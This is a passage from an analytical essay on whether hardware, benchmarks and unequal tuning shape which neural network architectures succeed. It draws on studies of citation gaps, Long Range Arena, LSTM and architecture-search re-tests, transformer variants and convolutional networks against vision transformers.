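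Hardware probably accounts for only a small part of this gap in most cases. Chen and colleagues found that papers with a company author reported about 85% more GPU capability than others on similar topics. If ten times the capability brings 61% more citations, 85% more brings about 14% more. To reach the 4.5-fold gap in the architecture survey, the papers involving industry would need about 1,400 times as much hardware. This estimate is rough because it applies figures from one set of papers to another. A company's flagship model may well use 1,400 times as many GPUs as a university experiment, but ordinary company papers do not, so their extra citations are more likely to come from reputation, publicity, ready-made code and downloadable models.

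### What successful ideas cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) measured influence by use instead of citations. He listed 36 innovations that Meta used to train Llama 3 or DeepSeek used to train V3. For each one, he estimated the total compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. Eight of the innovations concern architecture, and others include ways to prepare data or spread the work over many chips.

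All the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs. That is a twentieth of one academic-scale run, and would cost around $100 on today's chips. The table gives the figures for all eight architectural innovations in academic-scale runs.

| Innovation | Year | Academic-scale runs | Developed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 0.05 | Company |
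| RMSNorm, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network in a steady range | 2019 | 0.2 | University |
| SwiGLU, a gated version of the layer that transforms each token | 2020 | 0.7 | Company |
| Rotary position embedding, which encodes word order by rotating queries and keys | 2021 | 0.1 | Company |
| Grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share keys and values | 2023 | 2.4 | Company |
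| An adjustment to rotary embedding for longer inputs | 2023 | 13 | Company |
| DeepSeekMoE, which divides a layer into many small experts | 2024 | 150 | Company |
| Multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values | 2024 | 200 | Company |

The first four each took less compute than a single academic-scale run, yet three of them came from companies, so universities did not miss those three for lack of GPUs. Companies may have had more of the right people by then, or given them more freedom, which Llion Jones remembers having at Google. Companies also notice and use their own work more readily. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3, five came from DeepSeek. Universities produced seven of the 36 innovations in the whole list.

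Cottier and colleagues also found that Google, OpenAI and Meta were responsible for most of the innovations in the ten largest language models that developers had publicly documented by June 2023. Google's innovations appeared most often.

Barnett also estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more than eight H100s. He found hardware information for only 23 of them. Nine of those 23 needed more than eight H100s, and eight of the nine are methods for fitting very large models onto hardware or spreading their training across it. Such methods usually need many chips to test. All five architecture papers with known hardware stayed within the eight-H100 limit.

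He could not find the hardware for the other three, which include the two most expensive. Eight H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed would need about two and a half years to repeat DeepSeek's experiments on latent attention. A smaller set of experiments might have been enough to discover the idea, but a group with only eight H100s could not have tested it as DeepSeek did.

Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues to 2028, the typical one will use 10²⁴ FLOP, equivalent to nearly 1,300 academic-scale runs, and cost two to three million dollars. Companies' computing capacity has kept up with this trend, but public capacity has not. However, the trend measures how much compute teams used, not how much they needed, and a team with thousands of GPUs will often run a larger experiment just because it can.

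The estimates also leave out failed attempts and later tests by other teams. If a group has to try ten designs to find one that works, it uses roughly ten times the compute that the successful paper reports. Companies can absorb those failures more easily. The first transformer experiments used little compute, but it took much larger ones to show how much the design could do. By the 6*ND* rule, OpenAI's training of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens used nearly 8,000 times as much compute as the whole transformer paper.

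### How cheap ideas and unequal attention fit together

These results are compatible because researchers need very different amounts of compute to propose a design, to attract attention to it and to prove its value at scale. Four GPUs are often enough to propose one. Liang and colleagues found that academic teams produced most AI research and that their work was more novel, while company teams were several times more likely to produce the best-performing models. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) also reports that academic work is more novel in language research, in both papers and patents. Novelty here roughly means being unusual, so an unusual design can score well even if it fails.

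How much attention a paper gets depends only slightly on hardware for a typical paper, and more strongly for the rare paper that is very widely read. It also depends on things that tend to come with hardware, such as a famous employer or a model that others can use. An academic can get some of these by working with a company, but doing so may change the work. Liang and colleagues found that collaborations between universities and companies had the most impact, but were less novel than purely academic work. Companies may steer academics towards safer projects, or academics may look for a company partner only once an idea is ready for a large test.

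Compute matters most when researchers need to prove an idea at scale, because some ideas' advantages grow with size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two such changes could account for most of the improvement in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023. One was the move from LSTMs to transformers, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers can introduce such an idea with a small experiment without learning how valuable it is.

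The studies provide stronger support for the claim that resources decide who can test ideas than for the claim that resources decide which ideas win regardless of merit. Companies might receive more citations for their architectures because they get more publicity, or because their designs are better and more thoroughly tested. Citation counts would look much the same in either case. To separate these explanations, researchers could retest random samples of widely cited and neglected designs with equal tuning and see whether the neglected ones are worse.

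At least one conference tries to keep ideas from being rejected just because they have not been tested at large scale. According to Hao and colleagues, the Conference on Language Modeling reminds its reviewers that few authors can afford experiments at the largest scale. It accepts that some results from small experiments will not hold up in larger models, and asks reviewers to take that risk so that ideas that would hold up get a chance.

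## Whether benchmarks narrow the designs that are tried

Reviewers at other leading conferences have generally been less willing to take that risk. Koch and Peterson (2024) recount in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* how a top score on a shared benchmark gradually became almost a requirement for publication. If they are right, benchmarks could keep researchers close to existing designs even if every group had plenty of GPUs.

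### How a shared score rewards caution

Benchmarking spread through AI after the US defence research agency DARPA began using it in the late 1980s. DARPA had funded many ambitious projects that produced little, and it wanted a simple way to tell which projects were making progress. It gave every team the same task, such as transcribing speech, and scored their programs on data the teams had not seen. Researchers later adopted the method, and they often publish the results as a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score.

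A leaderboard lets people compare work from different groups, and it quickly settles questions that reviewers might argue about for months. It also gives researchers a strong reason to avoid risky designs. Suppose the best published model scores 80. A slightly changed version will usually score close to 80. A new design that nobody has tuned will probably score lower, but its score is harder to predict. The table shows the odds for each, assuming that scores follow bell curves with invented averages and spreads.

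| | Small change to the leading model | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80 | 76 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chance of scoring above 80 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Chance of scoring above 82 | 0.003% | 0.13% |

A researcher who needs a publication has more reason to choose the small change, which is about 22 times as likely to take the lead. The new design is about 40 times as likely to bring a large improvement, so the field would gain if more people took the risk, but nearly all of them would have nothing to publish. Koch and Peterson likewise say that once a paper's importance depends on a top score, the safest career choice is to improve the current leader slightly.

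Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks make it harder for a new design to overcome the leading design's head start in tuning and software. For example, researchers had proposed neural machine translation systems by 1997, but statistical systems stayed ahead on benchmarks until about 2014. This example gives the argument less support than it seems to, because neural systems in 1997 lacked the data and computing power to translate well, so the benchmarks probably ranked them correctly at the time. Lotfi and colleagues also accept that benchmarks eventually showed the merit of neural translation.

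Another of their examples shows that a paper can succeed without a top score. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones, did not claim to produce better images than existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

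Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that designs with low benchmark scores can keep scoring low because investment follows benchmark results. They say nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty as probabilities, would do if researchers put as much work into them as into neural networks.

### Fewer datasets, methods or topics?

Several teams have tried to measure whether AI research has become narrower. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, looked at which datasets researchers use. They took their data from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to datasets, and studied 133 tasks, such as recognising faces, from 2015 to 2020. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

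$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2 \bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset *i*, *n* is the number of datasets, and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses. The team multiplied the result by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small numbers of datasets. The corrected coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. If they used five datasets 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times, the coefficient would be 0.60, the median across tasks in 2020.

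After allowing for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 in five years. The trend was weaker in language processing, where even its direction depended on the details of the analysis. Across all fields, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. Researchers also often used datasets made for other purposes. Only about 7% of image-generation papers tested their models on data collected for that task.

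Other counts also show that a few datasets get most of the attention. According to *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), as many papers used the most popular 10% of language datasets as used the other 90%. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that in every field it covers, more than half of the papers with a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. Most new datasets attract little interest. In 2024, 83% of those on the sharing platform Hugging Face had fewer than a hundred downloads, according to *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025).

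A healthy field could easily produce the same figures. As Koch and colleagues note, researchers have to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good, and few institutions can afford to collect a large dataset. Researchers can also try very different designs on one dataset, as they did in the ImageNet contest that AlexNet won. The figures are better evidence that a few institutions influence what counts as a good score. Their influence could affect which designs researchers try, but Koch and colleagues did not test this.

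Koch and Peterson estimated how many papers appeared on each kind of machine learning method from 1993 to 2018. Before 2013, the most popular method changed several times. Then papers on neural networks multiplied, while the number on rival methods stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson say the rivals became less prominent because the field as a whole was growing so fast.

The graph would look the same if researchers had simply found a much better method. Koch and Peterson themselves say that other methods could not make such good use of GPUs and large datasets. Their graph also compares neural networks with other methods, not one neural architecture with another, and it stops a year after the transformer appeared. They also write that there were essentially no major innovations in network design between 2017 and 2021, which is too strong. DeltaNet, rotary position embedding and SwiGLU all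 date from 2020 or 2021, though the last two changed only small parts of the transformer.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* gives another reason benchmarks and neural networks might strengthen each other. Large networks are so hard to understand that reviewers have trouble judging them by anything except their scores.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the range of topics. They used software to find several hundred topics in the abstracts of AI papers on a large preprint archive. One of their measures of diversity is

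$$D = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

where $p_i$ is topic *i*'s share of the research and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two topics, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. *D* is therefore the average distance between two topics picked at random, with popular topics more likely to come up.

Diversity by this measure rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, then fell slightly in some of the team's checks. AI research therefore covered a wider range of topics in 2020 than before deep learning took off. Lotfi and colleagues overstate the study's findings when they cite it as showing that research has become narrower.

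Klinger and colleagues also compared samples of 1,000 papers and found that research involving companies was less diverse on every measure they used. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. The team ran 18 regressions on 188 organisations that published many AI papers. In five, companies were narrower than other organisations by more than twice the standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance. The other 13 found no difference that large in either direction. But the narrowest organisations seem to have included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for single organisations are very uncertain.

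The range of topics is a poor guide to the range of architectures. If chemists, lawyers and doctors all started using transformers, AI research would cover more topics with fewer designs. Diversity might also level off because researchers had found a good general method and already applied it nearly everywhere they could.

None of these teams counted architectures. To do so, a researcher could sort the papers in Wang and colleagues' survey by how far each design departs from the transformer. If benchmarks narrow the designs that are tried, designs should become more alike after a field adopts a popular benchmark, and more so than in fields without one.

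### The benchmark lottery

Narrowing does more harm if benchmarks don't reliably pick the best designs, and in 2021 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues argued that they often don't. A method can look superior just because of the tasks a benchmark happens to include, a problem they called the benchmark lottery. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li summarise some other problems that Dehghani's team identified. Researchers feel pressure to use the same benchmarks as their colleagues. Newer models benefit from what people learned by testing older ones on the same benchmark. Where a field has not agreed on a benchmark, researchers can choose one that suits their own model.

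Long Range Arena, a benchmark that Yi Tay, Dehghani and colleagues released in 2020, shows how much one task can matter. They tested the ordinary transformer and ten alternatives on long inputs to compare kinds of attention that need less computation. One task, ListOps, consists of nested arithmetic on lists of digits. The table gives the average scores of four designs with and without ListOps.

| Design | Average of five tasks | Average without ListOps |
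|---|---|---|
| BigBird | 55.0% | 59.8% |
| Transformer | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Performer | 51.4% | 59.8% |
| Sparse Transformer | 51.2% | 59.8% |

Across all five tasks, the Sparse Transformer came eighth out of eleven. Without ListOps, the nested arithmetic task, it nearly ties with BigBird and Performer for first, while the ordinary transformer drops from second to fifth. This can happen without anyone cheating, since reasonable people could disagree about whether ListOps belongs in the test.

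### How Long Range Arena misled researchers

In the benchmark's sixth task, Path-X, a model has to tell whether a dashed line connects two dots in a picture. The model receives the picture as a single row of 16,384 pixels. None of the eleven designs did better than guessing.

In 2021, Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré introduced S4, which did much better. S4 is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network whose memory *h* follows a simple linear rule:

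$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input and $y_t$ the output at step *t*. Before training, S4's developers set *A* to a matrix that makes the memory keep a compressed record of all the inputs so far. An improved version of S4 got 96% on Path-X and averaged 86% on the six tasks, 32 points more than the transformer. Many people concluded that state-space models handled long inputs far better than transformers.

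Ido Amos, Jonathan Berant and Ankit Gupta showed in 2023 that most of this advantage came from how people had trained the models. Long Range Arena left out pretraining to keep comparisons simple and limit the computing power needed, so each model learned only from labelled examples. In practice, developers nearly always pretrain transformers by having them predict missing or upcoming parts of their input. Amos and his colleagues pretrained a transformer this way on the benchmark's own data, so it saw no additional examples, and then trained it on each task as usual.

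| Task | Transformer without pretraining | Transformer with pretraining | S4 without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36% | 59% | 60% |
| Judging film reviews | 64% | 89% | 87% |
| Matching related documents | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Recognising objects in small photographs | 42% | 76% | 89% |
| Following a line in a small picture | 71% | 88% | 94% |
| Path-X | 50% (guessing) | 88% | 96% |
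| Average | 54% | 82% | 86% |

The average gap shrank from 32 points to about four, and it nearly disappeared on the three tasks without pictures. Pretraining helped S4 much less, and it made S4's special matrix largely unnecessary, because simpler state-space models could learn from the data what Gu's team had built in by hand. The original test had mostly measured how well each design's starting assumptions suited the tasks when there were few examples to learn from. That is useful to know, but it isn't a good reason to choose a design for a large language model, which learns from trillions of tokens.

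For about two years, the Long Range Arena benchmark made the transformer, the dominant design, look much worse than it was. This probably drew researchers to state-space models, the line of work that led to Mamba. If a fairer test had existed in 2021, fewer people might have worked on them. The misleading benchmark may have had the same useful effect as the stubborn scientists in Zollman's models, who keep a field from settling on one option too early.

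### What researchers say

Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 people in language processing in May and June 2022, and 88% agreed that the field focused too much on benchmark scores. Respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer. They expected 47% to agree that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also overestimated how useful their colleagues thought benchmarks were.

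This resembles the cascade model, because someone who reads hundreds of papers about benchmark scores may assume that their authors believe in benchmarks, when many just want to get published. But criticising benchmarks in a survey is easier than giving them up, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. The survey also predates ChatGPT's release, which may have changed many people's minds about scale.

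In a 2023 study, Sireesh Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers. The interviewees described a recurring cycle in which a new method succeeds, people rush to make the easy improvements, and other ideas become attractive again when those run out. If so, some of the narrowing is temporary. But the interviewees also saw changes with no historical parallel, including in the software that researchers share.

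The people Koch and Peterson interviewed gave similar reasons for staying with a proven approach. A scientist at Apple said that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement, while intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, expected researchers to develop new directions once the current approach had "run out of steam". Hybrids are a partial exception, since companies adopted them while larger models were still improving.

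### How benchmarks help outsiders

Benchmarks can also overturn established opinion. In DARPA's 1987 speech-recognition contest, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon competed with a statistical one from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly, and the next year it won decisively against more competitors. AlexNet's benchmark result changed opinion about neural networks in much the same way. A team with an unfashionable idea needs famous supporters less if it has a high score, and that score can break a cascade.

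Koch and Peterson's history also suggests that benchmarks alone don't explain why researchers try fewer designs. For about 25 years after that first contest, researchers used benchmarks and still had several competing methods. They attribute this partly to limited computing power, which kept the methods' scores close, and partly to reviewers who also valued other qualities. For example, many early papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could impress people by learning from little data.

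Another danger of shared tests is that researchers gradually tailor their models to them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because machine learning researchers put test data on the internet even though statisticians recommended locking it away. Thousands of people then tried to improve their scores on the same examples, which should have made the scores meaningless.

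In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether researchers had tailored their models to ImageNet's photographs by collecting new ones in the same way. Models did 11–14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same, and newer models lost less accuracy than older ones. Recht's team would expect tailoring to make the loss grow over time, so they thought it more likely that the new photographs were slightly different. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reviews this test and several later ones.

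The rankings were also similar on other data. Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other image-classification tasks and found almost the same order. Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt retrained six well-known designs on ImageNot, a dataset made to differ from ImageNet, and each gave about the same improvement as it had on the original. This result is especially relevant to architecture because the designs were retrained on new data.

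These are good reasons to think that the better of the designs people entered usually scored higher on ImageNet, but they don't show how a design that nobody entered would have done. Smaller differences between models are less reliable. When Lucas Beyer and colleagues had experts list every correct label for each photograph, the gains from one model to the next shrank. Ranking models correctly on fresh photographs also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison of architectures. In Long Range Arena, the gap between architectures shrank when the training changed and the data stayed the same.

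### What a high score can establish

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score supports a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, and that broader conclusions need more assumptions. Applying their approach to architectures gives something like this table.

| Conclusion from a benchmark win | What else has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model would also win on new examples of the same kind | The test examples are numerous, typical and independent of the model | Strong for ImageNet |
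| It would win on related tasks | Rankings stay similar from task to task | Good for image classification, poor for Long Range Arena |
| It won because of its architecture | Its rivals had training that suited them equally well | Long Range Arena failed this condition |
| No better architecture exists | Researchers have seriously tried a wide variety of designs | Scarce |

A review by 42 researchers found problems with many of the tests used for large language models (Oxford Internet Institute, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, 2025). *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) examines about 100 critiques of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. When a company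 can raise its score by spending more on computing power, the score partly measures its budget, and a poorer group's design may lose for that reason alone.

Even a perfect test could not establish that no better architecture exists. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar problem in sociology. In 2017, researchers entered 160 models in a contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, using surveys of their families since birth. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.23 for predicting material hardship and 0.03 for predicting whether someone would be laid off. These low scores would show that lives are unpredictable only if the models were varied enough and the surveys covered the right things. Similarly, transformers could lead every leaderboard because nothing better is possible, or because hardly anyone has entered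 a well-tuned alternative.

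## Whether claimed improvements survive equal tuning

Researchers who propose a design often spend months tuning it, then compare it with a baseline whose score they copied from an older paper. The new design may win only because of the extra tuning. To find out, someone has to retrain both with similar amounts of tuning, and several teams have done so since 2017.

### How extra runs can look like a better design

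Suppose two groups unknowingly test the same design under different names. Their results differ only because of seed noise, with a standard deviation of σ. One group can afford 20 runs and reports the best. The other can afford one run and reports that. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of *n* runs beats the design's true average by an expected

$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

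where φ(*x*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x* and Φ(*x*) is the share of the curve below *x*.

| Runs by the richer group | Average lead over a single run | Chance of coming out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16σ | 83% |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 95% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 99% |

With 20 runs, the richer group's design appears to be about 1.9σ better. The group comes out ahead 95% of the time because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to be the best, and 20 of them are its own. The apparent improvement comes from using 20 times as much compute and doesn't require any dishonesty.

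Real training runs behave much like this. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained the convolutional network ResNet-50 with 100 different seeds. Its ImageNet accuracy averaged 79.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. The best run reached 79.98%, 2.6 standard deviations above the average. A different seed did best on a second set of photographs, so the best run's lead was at least partly luck.

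In practice, the 20 runs usually differ in their hyperparameters too. Good settings do improve a model, so that part of the gain is real, but the rival model might have gained as much from the same search. Retraining the winner with new seeds shows how much of the gain was luck, but it doesn't correct for the unequal tuning.

### Old recurrent networks against new ones

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) gave an automatic tuner about 1,500 trials to find good settings for an LSTM. They also tuned two newer recurrent designs: the recurrent highway network, which processes its memory several times for each word, and a design that a computer program had selected from thousands of candidates.

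The table gives their results on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

| Design, with 24–28 million parameters | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
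| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Computer-selected design | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Tuning moved the LSTM from last place to first. A tuned highway network with 10 million parameters also beat the published version, which had 24 million.

The team estimated that a gap of 1.0 was large enough to be reliable. The LSTM's lead over the highway network is well above that. Its lead over the computer-selected design is less convincing, because the team tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but the other design with only one. With one layer each, the LSTM scored 59.5 and the other design 59.7 (lower is better). On a second dataset, again with one layer each, the LSTM won clearly, by 65.9 to 69.8. On a third, where the models predicted characters instead of words, the LSTM and the highway network almost tied.

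Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs. They thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well, which left less to gain. A group at Salesforce also found that a well-tuned LSTM could beat more complex designs. The group's follow-up paper, *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018), noted that such models had not yet succeeded on larger datasets.

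Careful tuning put the LSTM ahead of its recurrent rivals, but the transformer soon overtook it. The transformer paper had appeared a month before the re-test, and Kaplan and colleagues later found that transformers made better use of distant context.

### Automated search against random choice

The computer-selected design came from neural architecture search, in which a program proposes designs, tests them and uses the results to propose better ones. Early searches took thousands of GPU-days. Using that much compute is worthwhile only if the search finds better designs than random selection would with the same compute.

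Earlier published comparisons had made random search look poor by giving it very few attempts. On the Penn Treebank, the well-known search method ENAS was compared with one random design, and DARTS, another well-known method, with eight. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search the same two GPU-days as DARTS. They abandoned weak candidates early, which let them try more than 300 designs.

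| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Eight random designs | 59.4 |
| More than 300 random designs | 56.4 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 |
| Random designs that shared weights during the search | 55.5 |
| The same method with new seeds | 56.5 |

Random search with shared weights beat DARTS on the first attempt and lost on the second, so the ranking of the leading methods depended partly on luck. An LSTM with a hand-designed output layer scored 54.4, better than any of these methods. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 architecture search papers from leading conferences and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

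Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method, they trained eight designs it had found and eight random designs from the same search space. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the designs found by search did worse on average than the random ones. On the most widely used dataset, the best search method gained 0.69 percentage points over random choice, while better training techniques gained more than three. They also trained 32 random designs twice with different seeds, and about a quarter of all pairs of designs changed order in the ranking between the two runs.

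The searches added little because experts had already done most of the designing. They had assembled the options from parts they knew worked well together, so even the worst of 214 random designs got 96.2% of the images right, and the best got 97.6%. These results therefore don't mean that architecture is unimportant.

### Small changes to the transformer

Automated search also had trouble improving the transformer. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 variants at Google, including the Evolved Transformer, which came from such a search. Its final loss was 1.863, compared with 1.838 for a nearly standard transformer.

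The team trained all the variants with the same code and data, and nearly always the same settings. It kept either the number of parameters or the amount of arithmetic close to that of the baseline, which had 223 million parameters. Most variants brought no meaningful improvement. The table shows the main exceptions.

| Change | Final loss | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.838 | |
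| SwiGLU, a gated layer | 1.789 | Almost none |
| GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU | 1.792 | Almost none |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to keep numbers in a steady range | 1.821 | 5% faster |
| Mixture of experts | 1.785 | 2.9 times as many parameters |
| Switch Transformer, a simpler mixture of experts | 1.758 | 4.9 times as many parameters |
| Product key memory, which looks up stored values | 1.798 | 14 times slower, partly because of inefficient code |
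| Mixture of softmaxes, which combines several predictions of the next word | 1.821 | 36% slower |
| Two Synthesizer variants, which add learned patterns to attention | 1.828 | 9–31% more parameters |

Deeper models and separate word tables for input and output also helped a little. The larger gains well exceeded the variation between random seeds. In short training runs, SwiGLU's loss was 0.055 lower than the baseline's, which had a standard deviation of 0.005. SwiGLU's final loss was 2.7% lower. If Kaplan and colleagues' formula holds for these models, a similar gain from size alone would take about 40% more parameters.

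The failed variants may have failed only because they needed different settings. Narang and colleagues tested this on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They tried 25 configurations and cut its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary transformer had reached 2.182 after the same number of steps. They also argue that if settings were all that mattered, more variants should have happened to work well with the shared settings.

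Coding errors are another possible explanation. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code for them, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. But mixture of experts, Switch and Synthesizer all originated in the codebase the team used. Noam Shazeer, William Fedus and Yi Tay, who had led the work on SwiGLU, Switch and Synthesizer respectively, were also on the team. These three may have had good ideas, or they may have fitted their ideas to this particular codebase.

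Later adoption helps to separate these possibilities. SwiGLU, RMSNorm and a form of mixture of experts are among the innovations that Barnett traced in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, while Synthesizer never became common. Meta and DeepSeek wrote their own code and had strong financial reasons to drop anything useless, so the gains from the three adopted techniques probably did not depend on Google's software.

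### Convolutional networks against vision transformers

For most of the 2010s, convolutional networks led image recognition. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut pictures into small squares and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. This vision transformer did worse than ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, but better when trained on Google's private collection of 303 million. With the larger collection, it also needed a quarter to a half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. Many researchers took this as evidence that transformers make better use of large datasets.

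ResNet-50, the usual baseline, dates from 2015, and researchers often still trained it much as they had then. Its published accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 75.2% to 79.5% across papers. Wightman and colleagues raised it to 80.4% without changing the architecture. They trained for longer, altered the training images more and used a different optimiser, the rule for adjusting the network's weights to reduce its errors. Training took less than five days on four GPUs, which many university groups could have managed.

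They then tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, and trained both models with each recipe.

| Model | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each model wins when both are trained with its recipe, so training two designs identically does not make a comparison fair. In a fairer comparison, where each uses its own best recipe, the transformer leads by half a point. Moonshot reported that its hybrid beat full attention when both used the same recipe, but that recipe may have suited one of them better.

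*Revisiting ResNets* likewise found that training and scaling methods may matter more than architectural changes. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of both training and architectural changes in one series of experiments. They started with ResNet-50 and, without adding attention, gradually made it resemble Swin-T, a leading vision transformer that uses similar compute.

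| Step | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.1% |
| Modern training recipe | 78.8% |
| Layers redistributed, and the image cut into squares at the start | 79.5% |
| Separate filters for each channel, in a wider network | 80.5% |
| Blocks rearranged, and filters enlarged from 3×3 to 7×7 | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers | 81.3% |
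| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.4% |
| A different kind of normalisation, and separate layers that shrink the image | 82.0% |

The result, ConvNeXt, outperformed Swin-T, which scored 81.3%. Changes to training accounted for 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained, and changes to the design accounted for the rest. Liu and colleagues kept changes that raised the score, so some of the gain may be luck, but they averaged three seeds at each step, and the total gain is far larger than the variation between seeds. Many of the useful changes came from transformers, so work on transformers had produced good design ideas, even though attention was not necessary for this level of accuracy.

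The remaining claim was that transformers would outperform convolutional networks at large scale. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training NFNet, a convolutional design from 2021, on about four billion of Google's images, changing only simple settings such as the learning rate.

| Model | Type | Accuracy on ImageNet | Pretraining, in TPU-v4 core-hours |
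|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The comparison is imperfect because the transformers' scores come from other papers, and those models were trained on slightly fewer images. NFNet's designers had also optimised it for the TPU-v4, and it performs less well on other chips. Still, Smith and colleagues had good reason to conclude that there was no strong evidence that transformers do better in a fair test.

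Their result came three years after the vision transformer and relied on images that only Google had. By then, researchers had built a great deal on vision transformers, and most of those who combined images with text kept using them for the practical reason that the same components work for both. Even so, this case comes closest to supporting the claim that resources decide which ideas win, because the vision transformer's lead nearly vanished once its rival was trained with modern methods and enough compute, yet the rival remained less popular.

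### Language models in 2026

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the Google test at Tencent with 19 newer changes. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. The baseline averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points across three seeds.

Six changes seemed to help, six seemed to hurt and seven fell within the noise. But testing many changes creates the same problem as reporting the best of many runs. With 19 tests and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

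$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%$$

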